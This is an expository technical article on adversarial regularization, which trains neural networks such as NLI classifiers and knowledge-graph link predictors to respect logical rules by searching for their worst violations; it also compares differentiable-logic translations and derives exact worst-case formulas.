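# Adversarial regularization: training neural networks on their worst violations of logical rules

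## Training a network on its worst violations of a rule

Adversarial regularization trains neural networks to respect logical rules. A neural network computes an output from an input, such as a sentence or an image, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error on labelled examples. Because the loss depends only on these examples, a network can score well on them and still break rules that everyone accepts. Adversarial regularization adds a penalty for breaking a stated rule. A search procedure, called the adversary, looks for inputs on which the current network breaks the rule most, and training then lowers both the violation on those inputs and the error on the examples.

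Natural language inference supplies a simple case. In this task a network receives two sentences and assigns probabilities to three answers: the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradiction runs both ways. If sentence a contradicts sentence b, then b contradicts a:

$$\text{con}(a, b) \Rightarrow \text{con}(b, a)$$

The part of the rule before the arrow is its body, and the part after it is its head. The rule holds for all sentences, but a typical network treats (a, b) and (b, a) as separate inputs, and ordinary training does not require its two answers to follow the rule. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, found that three networks of the time broke the rule on 10 to 46 percent of the training pairs they had classified as contradictions.

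### An error that shows without a label

Let a be "Two boys ride a skateboard" and b "A man in a suit walks through a train station". Suppose that a network gives probability 0.90 to "a contradicts b" and 0.20 to "b contradicts a". The violation loss that Minervini and Riedel use for this rule is the probability of the body minus the probability of the head, or zero if that difference is negative:

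$$V = \max(0,\; p(\text{body}) - p(\text{head})) = \max(0,\; 0.90 - 0.20) = 0.70$$

If the two sentences are swapped, the difference is 0.20 − 0.90 and the loss is zero. Order therefore matters in a grounding of the rule, which is a choice of particular sentences for its variables, and a search has to try both orders.

We can see that something is wrong here without knowing whether the two sentences contradict each other. The two statements are either both true or both false, so 0.90 and 0.20 cannot both be good estimates. The same holds for rules about three sentences. "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays with a ball", which entails "The girl plays". If a network predicts both of these entailments but not that the first sentence entails the last, it has made a mistake, which we can detect without human annotation because entailment is transitive. This matters in practice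 because unlabelled sentences are cheaper to obtain than labelled ones, and the adversary can even compose new sentences itself.

However, the rule does not determine which of the two probabilities is wrong. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. A step against the gradient of V pushes the 0.90 down and the 0.20 up at the same time. If the sentences do contradict each other, pushing the 0.90 down is a mistake that only the labelled examples can correct.

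A network can also satisfy the rule trivially by never predicting contradiction. The rule's left-hand side is then never true, so the violation loss is zero on every pair. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), a paper on retraining image classifiers with attacks aimed at rule compliance, warns that a rule gets a perfect compliance score when its left-hand side is always false, even if the classifier is relying on a spurious shortcut. For both reasons, the violation loss works only as an addition to the ordinary loss on data.

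### One bad pair among a hundred

If the bad pair is in a collection with 99 other pairs that all have zero violation loss, the average-case penalty (the mean of V over the collection) is 0.70 / 100 = 0.007, while the worst-case penalty (the largest V) is 0.70. The network can therefore violate the rule badly on one pair and still have a mean close to zero. In general, a mean of m over N groundings guarantees only that no single violation exceeds N times m, and this bound is too loose to be useful when N is large.

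The gradients differ in the same proportion. The 99 harmless pairs contribute nothing, because the loss is flat wherever the head is safely more probable than the body. What remains in the average is one hundredth of the bad pair's gradient:

$$\nabla V_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{100}\,\nabla V_{\text{bad}}, \qquad \nabla V_{\text{worst}} = \nabla V_{\text{bad}}$$

Both point in the same direction. If nothing else mattered, one could multiply the average-case penalty by 100 and skip the search.

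An overall multiplier no longer accounts for the difference between the mean and worst-case penalties when there are several violations of different sizes. Suppose that 50 of the 99 harmless pairs had a small violation of 0.02 each. The mean rises to 0.017. Above zero the loss is a straight line, so each violating pair enters the average gradient with the same coefficient, whether it breaks the rule by 0.02 or by 0.70. The bad pair is one term among 51, and multiplying the whole gradient doesn't change its share. The worst-case penalty still puts its full weight on the bad pair. However, it ignores the 50 small violations until the large one has shrunk to their size, which is a drawback when small violations are common and large ones are rare outliers.

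A more basic difference is that an average over samples penalizes the bad pair only when that pair is drawn. Training works on small batches. With ten pairs drawn at random from the hundred, nine steps in ten contain no violation, and the penalty has no effect on them. Real sets of groundings are much larger. If one sentence pair in a million breaks the rule and each training step samples a hundred pairs, a violation appears about once in ten thousand steps. Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, search for violations for this reason, explaining that randomly chosen groundings often satisfy the rule already and produce less effective updates. Sampling and searching can give very different results. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier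 on data alone, and it satisfied a stability rule on 85.64 percent of random test samples but only 0.49 percent of samples found by search.

### The objective

Written out for any rule, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \Big[\, L_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{z \in A} V(z;\theta) \,\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, and L_data is the ordinary loss on labelled examples. A grounding of the rule, such as an ordered pair of sentences, is written z, and A is the set of groundings the adversary may search. V(z; θ) is the network's violation loss at z. The coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets how much a violation counts relative to the data loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. If the data loss in the example is 0.40 and λ is 0.1, the worst-case objective is 0.40 + 0.07 = 0.47, and the average-case objective is 0.4007.

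The inner maximum corresponds to the "for all" in a logical rule, because when it is zero, every grounding in A has a violation loss of zero.

Training depends heavily on which inputs are in the allowed set A. For sentences, Minervini and Riedel admit only text that a language model (a network that estimates how likely a string of words is) rates as plausible. Without such a filter, the adversary can produce large violations with meaningless strings of words, and training would focus on correcting those. For images, A is usually a small box around a training image, in which each pixel may change by at most ε.

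With a box around each image, the maximum also moves inside the average. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) search for the worst violation in each training example's box and then average the results. If one of a hundred training images has a bad neighborhood, its violation again gets only a hundredth of the weight in the penalty. The search is still useful within each box, which contains far too many possible images to sample well.

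Researchers mostly choose λ by trial and error. Minervini and Riedel tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on sentences, and Minervini and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10,000 on databases of facts, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the two losses. The 2026 work on Quantitative Linear Logic instead sets λ from the ratio of the sizes of the two losses' gradients, so that neither loss dominates.

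### The alternating loop

The inner maximum has an exact formula only for some simple rules and networks. In other cases, training usually alternates between two steps.

In the first half-step, the adversary changes the inputs while the weights stay fixed. It starts from a grounding, such as a pair of sentences from the training corpus, makes small changes to it, and keeps those that increase V. With images or other continuous inputs, it can follow the gradient of V with respect to the input, moving the input back into the allowed set after any step that takes it outside. In the second half-step, the training procedure holds the adversary's inputs fixed and updates the weights. It computes the data loss on a batch of labelled examples, adds λ times the violation loss on the fixed inputs, and takes a gradient step on the sum.

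Suppose one such step changes the bad pair's probabilities from 0.90 and 0.20 to 0.80 and 0.45. Its violation loss falls from 0.70 to 0.35. The step also slightly changes the network's answers on every other pair, and a pair that was harmless before may now have a loss of 0.50. Reusing the old pair would miss this new violation, so the search starts again with the new weights. Minervini and Riedel run a new search for every batch and add up the losses of several violations. Minervini and colleagues run one or ten search steps, followed by one or ten updates of the network.

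In rule-based training, the adversary is normally an optimization routine that searches for the network's largest violation of a rule. Unlike the adversary in a generative adversarial network, it has no weights of its own to train, and one search affects the next only by changing the network. The search can miss the largest violation, so what it finds is a lower bound on the maximum, and failing to find a violation does not prove that the network obeys the rule.

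### Ordinary adversarial training as a special case

Readers who have met adversarial training before will probably know it from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation of the remedy:

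$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

For each image x with label y, an inner search looks for the permitted change δ that most increases the classification loss L, and an outer optimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald and the field of robust optimization.

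Ordinary adversarial training always uses the same rule, that a small change to the input must not alter the label. The general objective becomes the adversarial training objective when the allowed set is the small changes around each image, the violation loss is the classification loss on the changed image, and the separate loss on unchanged images is dropped. Fischer and colleagues describe adversarial training as enforcing one specific constraint.

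With other rules, the search can move away from the training data. ACAS Xu, a well-known benchmark, is a set of networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its rules applies when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. "Clear of conflict" must then never rank as the worst of the five possible advisories. The rule covers a whole region of sensor readings, even if no training example lies in it, and allows any ranking that doesn't put "clear of conflict" last. Symmetry and transitivity also differ from the image case because they relate the network's answers on two or three inputs, so the answers can violate the rule together even if each looks right on its own.

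### From grounded facts to formal verification

Rule losses of this kind grew out of research on databases of facts. Rocktäschel, Singh and Riedel (2015), in *Injecting Logical Background Knowledge into Embeddings for Relation Extraction*, trained vector representations of relations to infer facts missing from a database, and added loss terms for rules such as "whoever is a professor at an institution is an employee of it". They grounded each rule in particular entities and gave every grounding its own term. Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2016), in *Lifted Rule Injection for Relation Embeddings*, pointed out that on a large database even "every man is mortal" produces an enormous number of terms, and that the rule was not guaranteed to hold for facts outside the training set. They avoided grounding by constraining the relation vectors themselves. If every component of an entity pair's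 vector is non-negative, and every component of the vector for "professor at" is no larger than the corresponding component for "employee of", the implication holds for all pairs. However, this method handled only simple implications in one type of model.

The 2017 paper by Minervini and colleagues introduced the adversary, which searches among the vectors that could represent entities rather than among the actual entities, so the amount of computation does not grow with the size of the database. Their framework includes the 2016 method as a case in which the inner maximum has an exact solution, and also handles transitivity. A year later, Minervini and Riedel applied the idea to sentences, where the adversary has to edit words. In 2019, DL2 replaced the hand-built loss for each rule with a small language in which a user can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". A fixed translation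 turns the result into a loss.

Other translations followed, and *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common language for comparing them. By then the subject had moved closer to formal verification, which proves properties of programs. Flinkow and colleagues describe a cycle in which a solver tries to prove that a trained network obeys a rule. If the proof fails, training resumes with the same rule, and the solver tries again. In their 2026 experiments, they check the trained network with gradient search and, more strictly, with the solver Marabou.

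Evidence about adversarial regularization comes from mathematical analysis, experiments and formal verification. Mathematical analysis can establish whether a violation loss of zero means that the rule holds, and when a search is guaranteed to reach the maximum, but it can't estimate how often a network trained on real data will fail. Experiments on knowledge graphs, sentences and images can estimate this and measure any change in accuracy, but they count only the violations that appear in the test data or that a search finds. Showing that the search caused an improvement requires a comparison network trained with the same violation loss on randomly sampled inputs, preferably for the same computing time, since each search step adds computation. Formal verification can prove that no violation exists in the allowed set around a test input, including at points no search visited, but the proof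 doesn't cover inputs outside that set.

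## Theory: turning a logical rule into a loss

The adversary's search and the repair of the weights both depend on the slope of the violation loss. The most literal translation of a rule assigns a loss of 1 when the network breaks it and 0 otherwise. This loss is always accurate, but it is flat except at the jump between 0 and 1, so it gives neither step a direction to follow. A usable loss must separate satisfied rules from broken ones and also slope wherever either step can still make progress. Researchers call translations that produce such losses differentiable logics. The ones below differ most in how they translate "and".

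### "If", with the minimum as "and"

The loss max(0, p(body) − p(head)) needs one more ingredient when the body of a rule has several parts. The transitivity of entailment has two:

$$\text{ent}(a,b) \wedge \text{ent}(b,c) \Rightarrow \text{ent}(a,c)$$

In their work on databases of facts and on sentences, Minervini and his co-authors take the smaller of the two values as the value of the body. Logicians call this choice the Gödel t-norm. A t-norm extends "and" from true and false to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If a network gives the two entailments in the body probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the one in the head 0.3, the loss is

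$$V = \max(0,\; \min(0.9,\, 0.7) - 0.3) = 0.4$$

A training step on this loss lowers the 0.7, raises the 0.3 and leaves the 0.9 unchanged. If the 0.9 was the mistake, this grounding will never correct it, because the 0.7 remains the smaller of the two as it falls.

The usual loss combines the "and" of Gödel's logic with the "if" of Jan Łukasiewicz's, which is where the subtraction comes from. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard definitions side by side. In Łukasiewicz's logic, the truth of an implication is min(1, 1 − body + head), and one minus this is exactly max(0, body − head). In Gödel's logic, an implication is fully true if the head is at least as true as the body, and otherwise it is only as true as the head. One minus that value would be 0.7 in the example. It would still be 0.7 with the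 body at 0.31, then drop to zero at 0.30, so training would get no signal to lower the body.

### DL2's translation

DL2 extends this approach from implications to any combination of comparisons. A comparison relates two terms, t and t′, which can be any numbers computed from the inputs and the weights, such as output probabilities, as long as they have gradients almost everywhere. Fischer and colleagues define the loss L piece by piece:

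| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | a constant ξ > 0 if t = t′, otherwise 0 |
| t = t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t", which is \|t − t′\| |
| t < t′ | the loss of "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′" |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |

DL2 has no separate translation for "not", because every satisfied rule has a loss of zero, and how badly the network breaks the opposite rule can't be calculated from that zero. Instead, before translating a rule, DL2 moves each "not" inwards until it applies only to comparisons. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B", and "not (A or B)" becomes "not A, and not B". The negated comparison "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t. An implication "if A then B" becomes "not A, or B".

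Fischer and colleagues' theorem that L is zero if and only if the rule is satisfied follows directly from the table. A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only when every one is zero, and a product is zero only when at least one factor is. The theorem concerns one set of inputs and one setting of the weights. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach zero loss, or that a small loss means a small violation.

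The contradiction rule shows why the last point matters. It can be written as the comparison con(a, b) ≤ con(b, a), which gives the earlier loss of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. It can also be written as a condition that if con(a, b) is at least 0.5, then con(b, a) must be too. DL2 turns this into "con(a, b) < 0.5 or con(b, a) ≥ 0.5", and the loss is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. If training then brings the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49, the network still breaks both versions of the rule. The comparison gives a loss of 0.02 with gradients of size 1, while the product gives a loss of 0.0001 with gradients of size 0.01, because the product's gradients shrink as the two violations do.

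Negation also helps the adversary find violations. Where a rule already holds, its loss is zero and usually flat, so the adversary has no gradient to follow toward a nearby violation. Fischer and colleagues' adversary therefore minimizes the loss of the negated rule, which still has a nonzero gradient there.

### A flat gradient at (0.2, 0.2)

Some translations are flat even where the rule is far from satisfied. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with Probabilistic Soft Logic, an older framework that works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The rule is that two numbers x₀ and x₁, both between 0 and 1, should both equal 1. Probabilistic Soft Logic translates it using Łukasiewicz's "and":

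$$\max(x_0 + x_1 - 1,\; 0)$$

Fischer and colleagues call this expression a loss, but it equals 1 at (1, 1) and so measures truth. An optimizer should therefore maximize it, or minimize one minus it. Both fail from (0.2, 0.2) because the gradient there is (0, 0). The sum inside the maximum is −0.6, so the maximum is 0 and stays 0 after a small change to either number. The optimization stops where it started, far from satisfying the rule.

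DL2's loss for the same rule is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|. At the starting point, the loss is 1.6 and its gradient is (−1, −1). Eight steps of size 0.1 against this gradient bring both numbers to 1.

The flat region in this example covers half of the square of possible starting points, and this share grows quickly with the length of the rule. For ten conditions, Łukasiewicz's "and" is above zero only if the degrees of truth add up to more than nine. For five conditions, the sum must exceed four, which has a probability of only 1 in 120 if the degrees of truth are drawn uniformly at random.

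Multiplying the degrees of truth avoids a gradient of exactly zero. At (0.2, 0.2) the product is 0.04 and its gradient is (0.2, 0.2), so following the gradient raises both degrees of truth. But with ten conditions at 0.2 each, every component of the gradient is 0.2⁹, or about 0.0000005, which is too small for an optimizer to make progress in practice. Each component of DL2's gradient has size 1 however many conditions there are.

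### Shadow-lifting

The minimum has a gradient everywhere except at ties, but only for one part of the rule at a time. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a simulated robot learns from a numerical reward. They described the robot's task in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements over time such as "visit both regions at least every four seconds". A score called robustness measures how well the robot meets the task, and is positive when the robot succeeds and negative when it fails. If "and" is the minimum, improving any part other than the worst leaves the score unchanged, as does improving just one of several parts tied for worst.

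Varnai and Dimarogonas call an "and" shadow-lifting if every part of a conjunction receives some gradient. Formally, let A combine the scores ρ₁ to ρ_M of the M parts. For every part i and every ρ ≠ 0,

$$\frac{\partial A(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_M)}{\partial \rho_i}\bigg|_{\rho_1 = \dots = \rho_M = \rho} > 0$$

The formula applies only where all parts have the same score. Later papers use the term more broadly. Flinkow and colleagues require the result to increase strictly with every part's score, whatever the scores are.

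Shadow-lifting conflicts with two properties that "and" has in ordinary logic. An operation is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative if the grouping of three or more parts makes no difference. Suppose we have the scores (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε) for a small positive ε. If "and" is idempotent and associative, we can merge the repeated scores, so both triples reduce to (1, 1 + ε) and must have the same value. But under shadow-lifting the second triple should score higher, because it has one more improved part. Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that if the operation is smooth, idempotent and unaffected by order, its derivative with respect to each of M equal parts is exactly 1/M. The two triples should then have different values, about 1 + ε/3 and 1 + 2ε/3.

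No operation can therefore be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. The 2020 paper makes this point in a remark supported by the example of the two triples, and Flinkow and colleagues later refer to it as a no-go theorem. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, compared the existing logics on these properties:

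| Translation of "and" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| Sum (DL2) | no | yes | yes |
| Weighted average (STL) | yes | no | yes |

DL2's sum lacks idempotence, so stating a condition twice doubles its loss. A rule with fifty conditions also tends to weigh more heavily against the data loss than a rule with two, even if the network breaks each condition by the same amount. The STL operation lacks associativity. "(A and B) and C" can differ from "A and (B and C)", and Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore define it for a whole list of parts at once. When the worst score ρ_min is negative, the formula is

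$$A = \rho_{\min}\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{r_i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\rho_{\min}} - 1, \qquad w_i = e^{\nu r_i}$$

This is an average with weights w_i. The worst part has weight 1, and the other parts have less weight the better they are satisfied. The parameter ν > 0 sets how quickly the weight falls, and as ν grows, the average approaches the minimum.

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the operation on a robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, with 25 learning runs per setting. Among the successful runs, those with the new score met the task 20 to 25 percent faster than those with the minimum. When a controller guided the robot's exploration, every run with either score found a feasible solution. Without guidance, 84 percent of runs with the minimum found one, compared with 60 percent with the new score and 48 percent with an older score that is also shadow-lifting.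 Shadow-lifting can speed up learning, but on this one task it did not make success more likely.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow and colleagues' Quantitative Linear Logic, from 2026, is associative and shadow-lifting, and it departs from idempotence only by a small, adjustable amount. A rule's value can be any real number. It is negative when the rule holds, positive when the network breaks it, and zero at the boundary. Unlike DL2, the logic doesn't clip comparisons at zero, so t ≤ t′ becomes the signed difference t − t′. "Not" reverses the sign, and "if A then B" is the value of B minus the value of A. If a statement with probability p has the value −p, the rule's value is therefore the body's probability minus the head's, without the clipping.

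The design borrows its operations from machine learning, where losses and similar quantities naturally add up. It also follows linear logic, which treats statements as resources that one cannot copy freely and has two kinds of "and". One combines independent statements, and Flinkow and colleagues translate it as a sum. The other combines statements that share a context, and it becomes a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. "Or" has a matching smooth version of the minimum:

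$$a \wedge b = \tfrac{1}{p}\log\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right), \qquad a \vee b = -\tfrac{1}{p}\log\left(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\right)$$

The parameter p is called hardness. As p grows, the two operations approach the exact maximum and minimum. Flinkow and colleagues use this smooth pair, rather than the sum, to train networks.

A small rule shows how the choices differ. Let the rule be "a ≤ 0.2 and b ≤ 0.2", and let the network produce a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. The two conditions are off by 0.3 and 0.1. DL2 adds these violations. The minimum of two degrees of truth corresponds to the maximum of two violations. For log-sum-exp with p = 10, the loss is

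$$\tfrac{1}{10}\log\left(e^{3} + e^{1}\right) \approx 0.313$$

The table also includes the STL operation, with its sign reversed to make it a loss and with ν = 3, the value Varnai and Dimarogonas used in their simulations. A positive gradient means training lowers the number.

| "And" | Loss | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (DL2) | 0.400 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum of the violations | 0.300 | 1 | 0 |
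| Log-sum-exp, p = 10 | 0.313 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| STL, ν = 3 | 0.283 | 0.97 | −0.09 |

The sum has the same gradient for both conditions, although the network violates the first by three times as much. The maximum has no gradient for b until a has fallen to 0.3. With log-sum-exp, most of the gradient goes to the worse violation and about an eighth goes to b. That share depends on p. It is 45 percent at p = 1 and about two billionths at p = 100, which is far too small to affect training.

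In the STL row, the gradient has the wrong sign, so a training step would raise b, away from its limit of 0.2. If b improves from 0.30 to 0.25, the loss goes up from 0.283 to 0.287. The definition of shadow-lifting allows this because it covers only equal violations, and these two are unequal. Varnai and Dimarogonas knew of the problem and showed that the properties they required of "and" make it unavoidable. As one part of a broken conjunction keeps improving, the score must first rise and then fall back to the level of the worst part. Flinkow and colleagues count STL among the shadow-lifting logics, but it does not meet their own, stricter wording of the definition. They do report that its gradients differ considerably from those of the exact maximum.

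The treatment of comparisons matters most once the rule holds. With a = b = 0.1, both conditions are satisfied with 0.1 to spare, and DL2's loss and gradient are both zero. In Quantitative Linear Logic the two differences are −0.1, the loss is about −0.031, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.5). An adversary can follow this gradient directly towards a violation, without first negating the rule. Flinkow and colleagues present this as an advantage for the search. It is also a drawback for training, since the network can keep lowering the loss by satisfying the rule by a wider margin, which may reduce its accuracy on the data. The two components of the log-sum-exp gradient always add up to 1, so their total does not shrink as the comparisons become satisfied. Flinkow and colleagues note that a user could add a clipped comparison to the language.

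Smoothness also causes errors near the boundary between satisfied and broken rules. "A and A" exceeds A by (log 2)/p, or 0.069 at p = 10. If two conditions each hold with 0.05 to spare, their conjunction has the value −0.05 + 0.069 = 0.019, so a satisfied rule counts as broken. The error for "or" goes the other way and is more serious. If the network breaks both alternatives by 0.05, the disjunction has the value −0.019 and counts as satisfied. Flinkow and colleagues proved that a rule is true exactly when its value is at most zero, but this soundness theorem applies at p = ∞, and they train with finite p. They acknowledge that they have not proved bounds linking the value of the smooth loss to the exact rule. Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable, because Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no "and" can be idempotent, be smooth everywhere and always have the correct sign.

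When Flinkow and colleagues trained a network with this logic rather than a competing one, a solver could usually prove the rule around a larger share of test images. However, their experiments could not separate the effect of the smooth connectives from that of the unclipped comparisons.

### What the proofs cover

Ślusarz and colleagues put several of these logics into one typed language, the Logic of Differentiable Logics, to prove results about them in the same terms. They call a logic sound if every formula with the value "true" is provable in a standard calculus for first-order logic, and complete if every provable formula has the value "true". They found Gödel's logic and DL2 sound but incomplete. For example, their translation for Gödel's logic gives the false statement 5 ≤ 3 a degree of truth of 0.75, because the two numbers are not far apart in relative terms. Its negation, which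 is true, then gets only 0.25. Training with this translation would keep penalizing a network for a rule that it already satisfies.

The result for DL2 is consistent with Fischer and colleagues' theorem, which holds in both directions. That theorem concerns whether comparisons and their combinations are true at given inputs, while Ślusarz and colleagues measure DL2 against everything provable in a calculus with quantifiers, implication and negation.

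These proofs contain many similar cases, and it is easy to get one wrong. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, found mistakes in earlier proofs done on paper when they rebuilt six logics in Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows formally. One proof had treated the Yager fuzzy logic as sound by analogy with the others, although Yager generalizes Łukasiewicz's logic, which is unsound. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds degrees of truth up to a limit of 1. The statement "5 ≤ 3" has degree 0.75, so "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3" gets min(0.75 + 0.75, 1) = 1, which means fully true. If a loss relied on this "or", training would stop with the rule still broken.

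Affeldt and colleagues also completed the proof that the STL operation is shadow-lifting, because the published proof covered only one of its two main cases. They gave the first proof that STL is sound, but only without negation. With negation, 3 = 3 and its negation would both count as true, because 3 = 3 has a score of 0 and reversing the sign of 0 gives 0. Quantitative Linear Logic has the same overlap at zero, but its soundness theorem still holds because Flinkow and colleagues define truth so that a statement and its negation are both true there.

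In their 2026 extension of this work, Affeldt and colleagues examined the logics as algebraic structures. They proved that the STL operation converges to the minimum as ν goes to infinity, and that in the limit it becomes associative and stops being shadow-lifting. They also gave DL2 a system of formal inference rules and proved it sound.

The rules in adversarial regularization begin with "for all", but neither version of the formalization includes quantifiers. Fischer and colleagues handle "for all" through the adversary, outside DL2's constraint language, while Ślusarz and colleagues define it within their own language. Over a finite set, their "for all" is a repeated "and", and "there exists" is a repeated "or". Over an infinite set, such as all images in a box, they assume a probability distribution and interpret "for all" as a minimized expected value, which is the expected degree of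 truth in a ball around the point where the rule is least true, as the radius shrinks to zero. "There exists" uses the point where the rule is most true. As printed, the formula does not divide by the probability of the ball, so for an ordinary bounded density it would go to zero whatever the rule. With that division, it gives the degree of truth at the point where the rule is least true, which fits their description of DL2's adversarial search as a special case.

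Under this interpretation, the choice of "and" affects what the adversary has to search for. Suppose a network breaks condition A by 0.3 at one input and condition B by 0.3 at another, and satisfies both everywhere else. For the rule "for all inputs, A and B", DL2 adds the violations of A and B at each input, so the worst violation is 0.3. If we write the rule as "for all inputs A, and for all inputs B", two separate searches find 0.3 each, and the total is 0.6. The two rules are equivalent in ordinary logic, but of the logics that Ślusarz and colleagues compare, only Gödel's gives them the same value, because the largest of several maxima is the same whatever order we take them in. In either form, the value depends on the worst input in the set, and the definition provides no method for finding it.

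## Theory: finding the worst violation

For a few simple models and rules, a short formula gives the worst violation exactly, with no search at all.

### Exact solutions for link predictors

A link predictor scores possible facts, so that facts that are missing from a database but probably true get high scores. DistMult, one of the simplest, represents each entity and each relation as a vector of k numbers. It scores the fact that X stands in relation r to Y as

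$$s_r(X, Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_{r,i}\, h_{X,i}\, h_{Y,i}$$

where θ_r is the vector of the relation, and h_X and h_Y are the vectors of the entities. Take the rule b(X, Y) ⇒ r(X, Y), where b could be "professor at" and r "employee of". Minervini and colleagues use the same violation loss as before, with scores in place of probabilities. With δ = θ_b − θ_r, the body's score minus the head's is

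$$s_b(X, Y) - s_r(X, Y) = \sum_i \delta_i\, h_{X,i}\, h_{Y,i}$$

The adversary chooses h_X and h_Y from an allowed set. This set must be bounded, because doubling both vectors multiplies every score by four and violations could otherwise grow indefinitely. For the allowed set, Minervini and colleagues consider the unit cube, where every component lies between 0 and 1, and the unit sphere, where every vector has length 1.

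On the cube, each product h_{X,i} h_{Y,i} lies between 0 and 1, and the adversary can set each one independently. It chooses 1 where δ_i is positive and 0 where δ_i is negative, so the worst violation is the sum of the positive components:

$$V_{\text{cube}} = \sum_i \max(0, \delta_i)$$

On the sphere, components can be negative, but the adversary cannot make every product large at once, because each vector has a fixed length to divide among its components. For any two vectors of length 1,

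$$\sum_i \delta_i\, h_{X,i}\, h_{Y,i} \;\le\; \max_i |\delta_i| \sum_i |h_{X,i}|\,|h_{Y,i}| \;\le\; \max_i |\delta_i|$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The adversary reaches this bound by putting the whole length of both vectors into the component with the largest |δ_i|. It gives the two entries the same sign if δ_i is positive and opposite signs if δ_i is negative. The worst violation is therefore max |δ_i|. Minervini and colleagues obtain both results from the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions.

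Suppose that θ_b = (0.2, 0.1) and θ_r = (0.6, 0.4), so δ = (−0.4, −0.3). The table gives the worst violation of the rule and of its converse, "every employee is a professor":

| Rule | δ | Unit cube | Unit sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| b ⇒ r | (−0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 0.4 |
| r ⇒ b | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The first rule's worst violation on the cube is zero. This proves that "employee of" scores at least as high as "professor at" for every pair of entities whose vectors lie in the cube, including entities added to the database later. The converse does not hold, as intended.

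On the sphere, the adversary can choose h_X = (1, 0) and h_Y = (−1, 0). The score for b is then −0.2 and the score for r is −0.6, so the violation is 0.4. Because the formula does not depend on the sign of δ, a rule and its converse always have the same worst violation. The penalty reaches zero only when θ_b = θ_r, in which case the model gives "professor at" and "employee of" identical scores for every pair. A one-way implication cannot hold over the whole sphere, although it may hold among the entities in the database.

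DistMult also has a weakness that no penalty can repair. Swapping X and Y leaves its score unchanged, so it treats every relation as symmetric. ComplEx, an extension of DistMult, avoids this by using complex numbers, and Minervini and colleagues derive exact formulas for it too. For the rule that r is symmetric, the worst violation on the sphere is twice the largest imaginary part of θ_r in absolute value, and on the cube it is twice the sum of their absolute values. A relation is therefore symmetric for all entity vectors when the imaginary parts of its own vector are zero. For b(X, Y) ⇒ r(X, Y) on the cube, the worst violation is

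$$\sum_i \Big[ \max(0, \delta_i^{R}) + \max(\delta_i^{R}, |\delta_i^{I}|) \Big]$$

where R and I mark the real and imaginary parts of δ_i. It is zero when every real part of θ_r is at least as large as the corresponding part of θ_b and the imaginary parts are equal. If the head swaps the entities, as in "if X is a parent of Y, then Y is a child of X", the imaginary parts must instead be equal in size and opposite in sign.

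The cube formula for DistMult had appeared a year earlier in the "lifted" method of Demeester and colleagues, who reached it by a different route. They started from the total violation over all entity pairs in the database, with one non-negative vector t for each pair. After scaling t so that its components add up to 1, the score difference is a weighted average of the δ_i. For a convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality says that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses:

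$$\ell\Big(\sum_i t_i \delta_i\Big) \;\le\; \sum_i t_i\, \ell(\delta_i)$$

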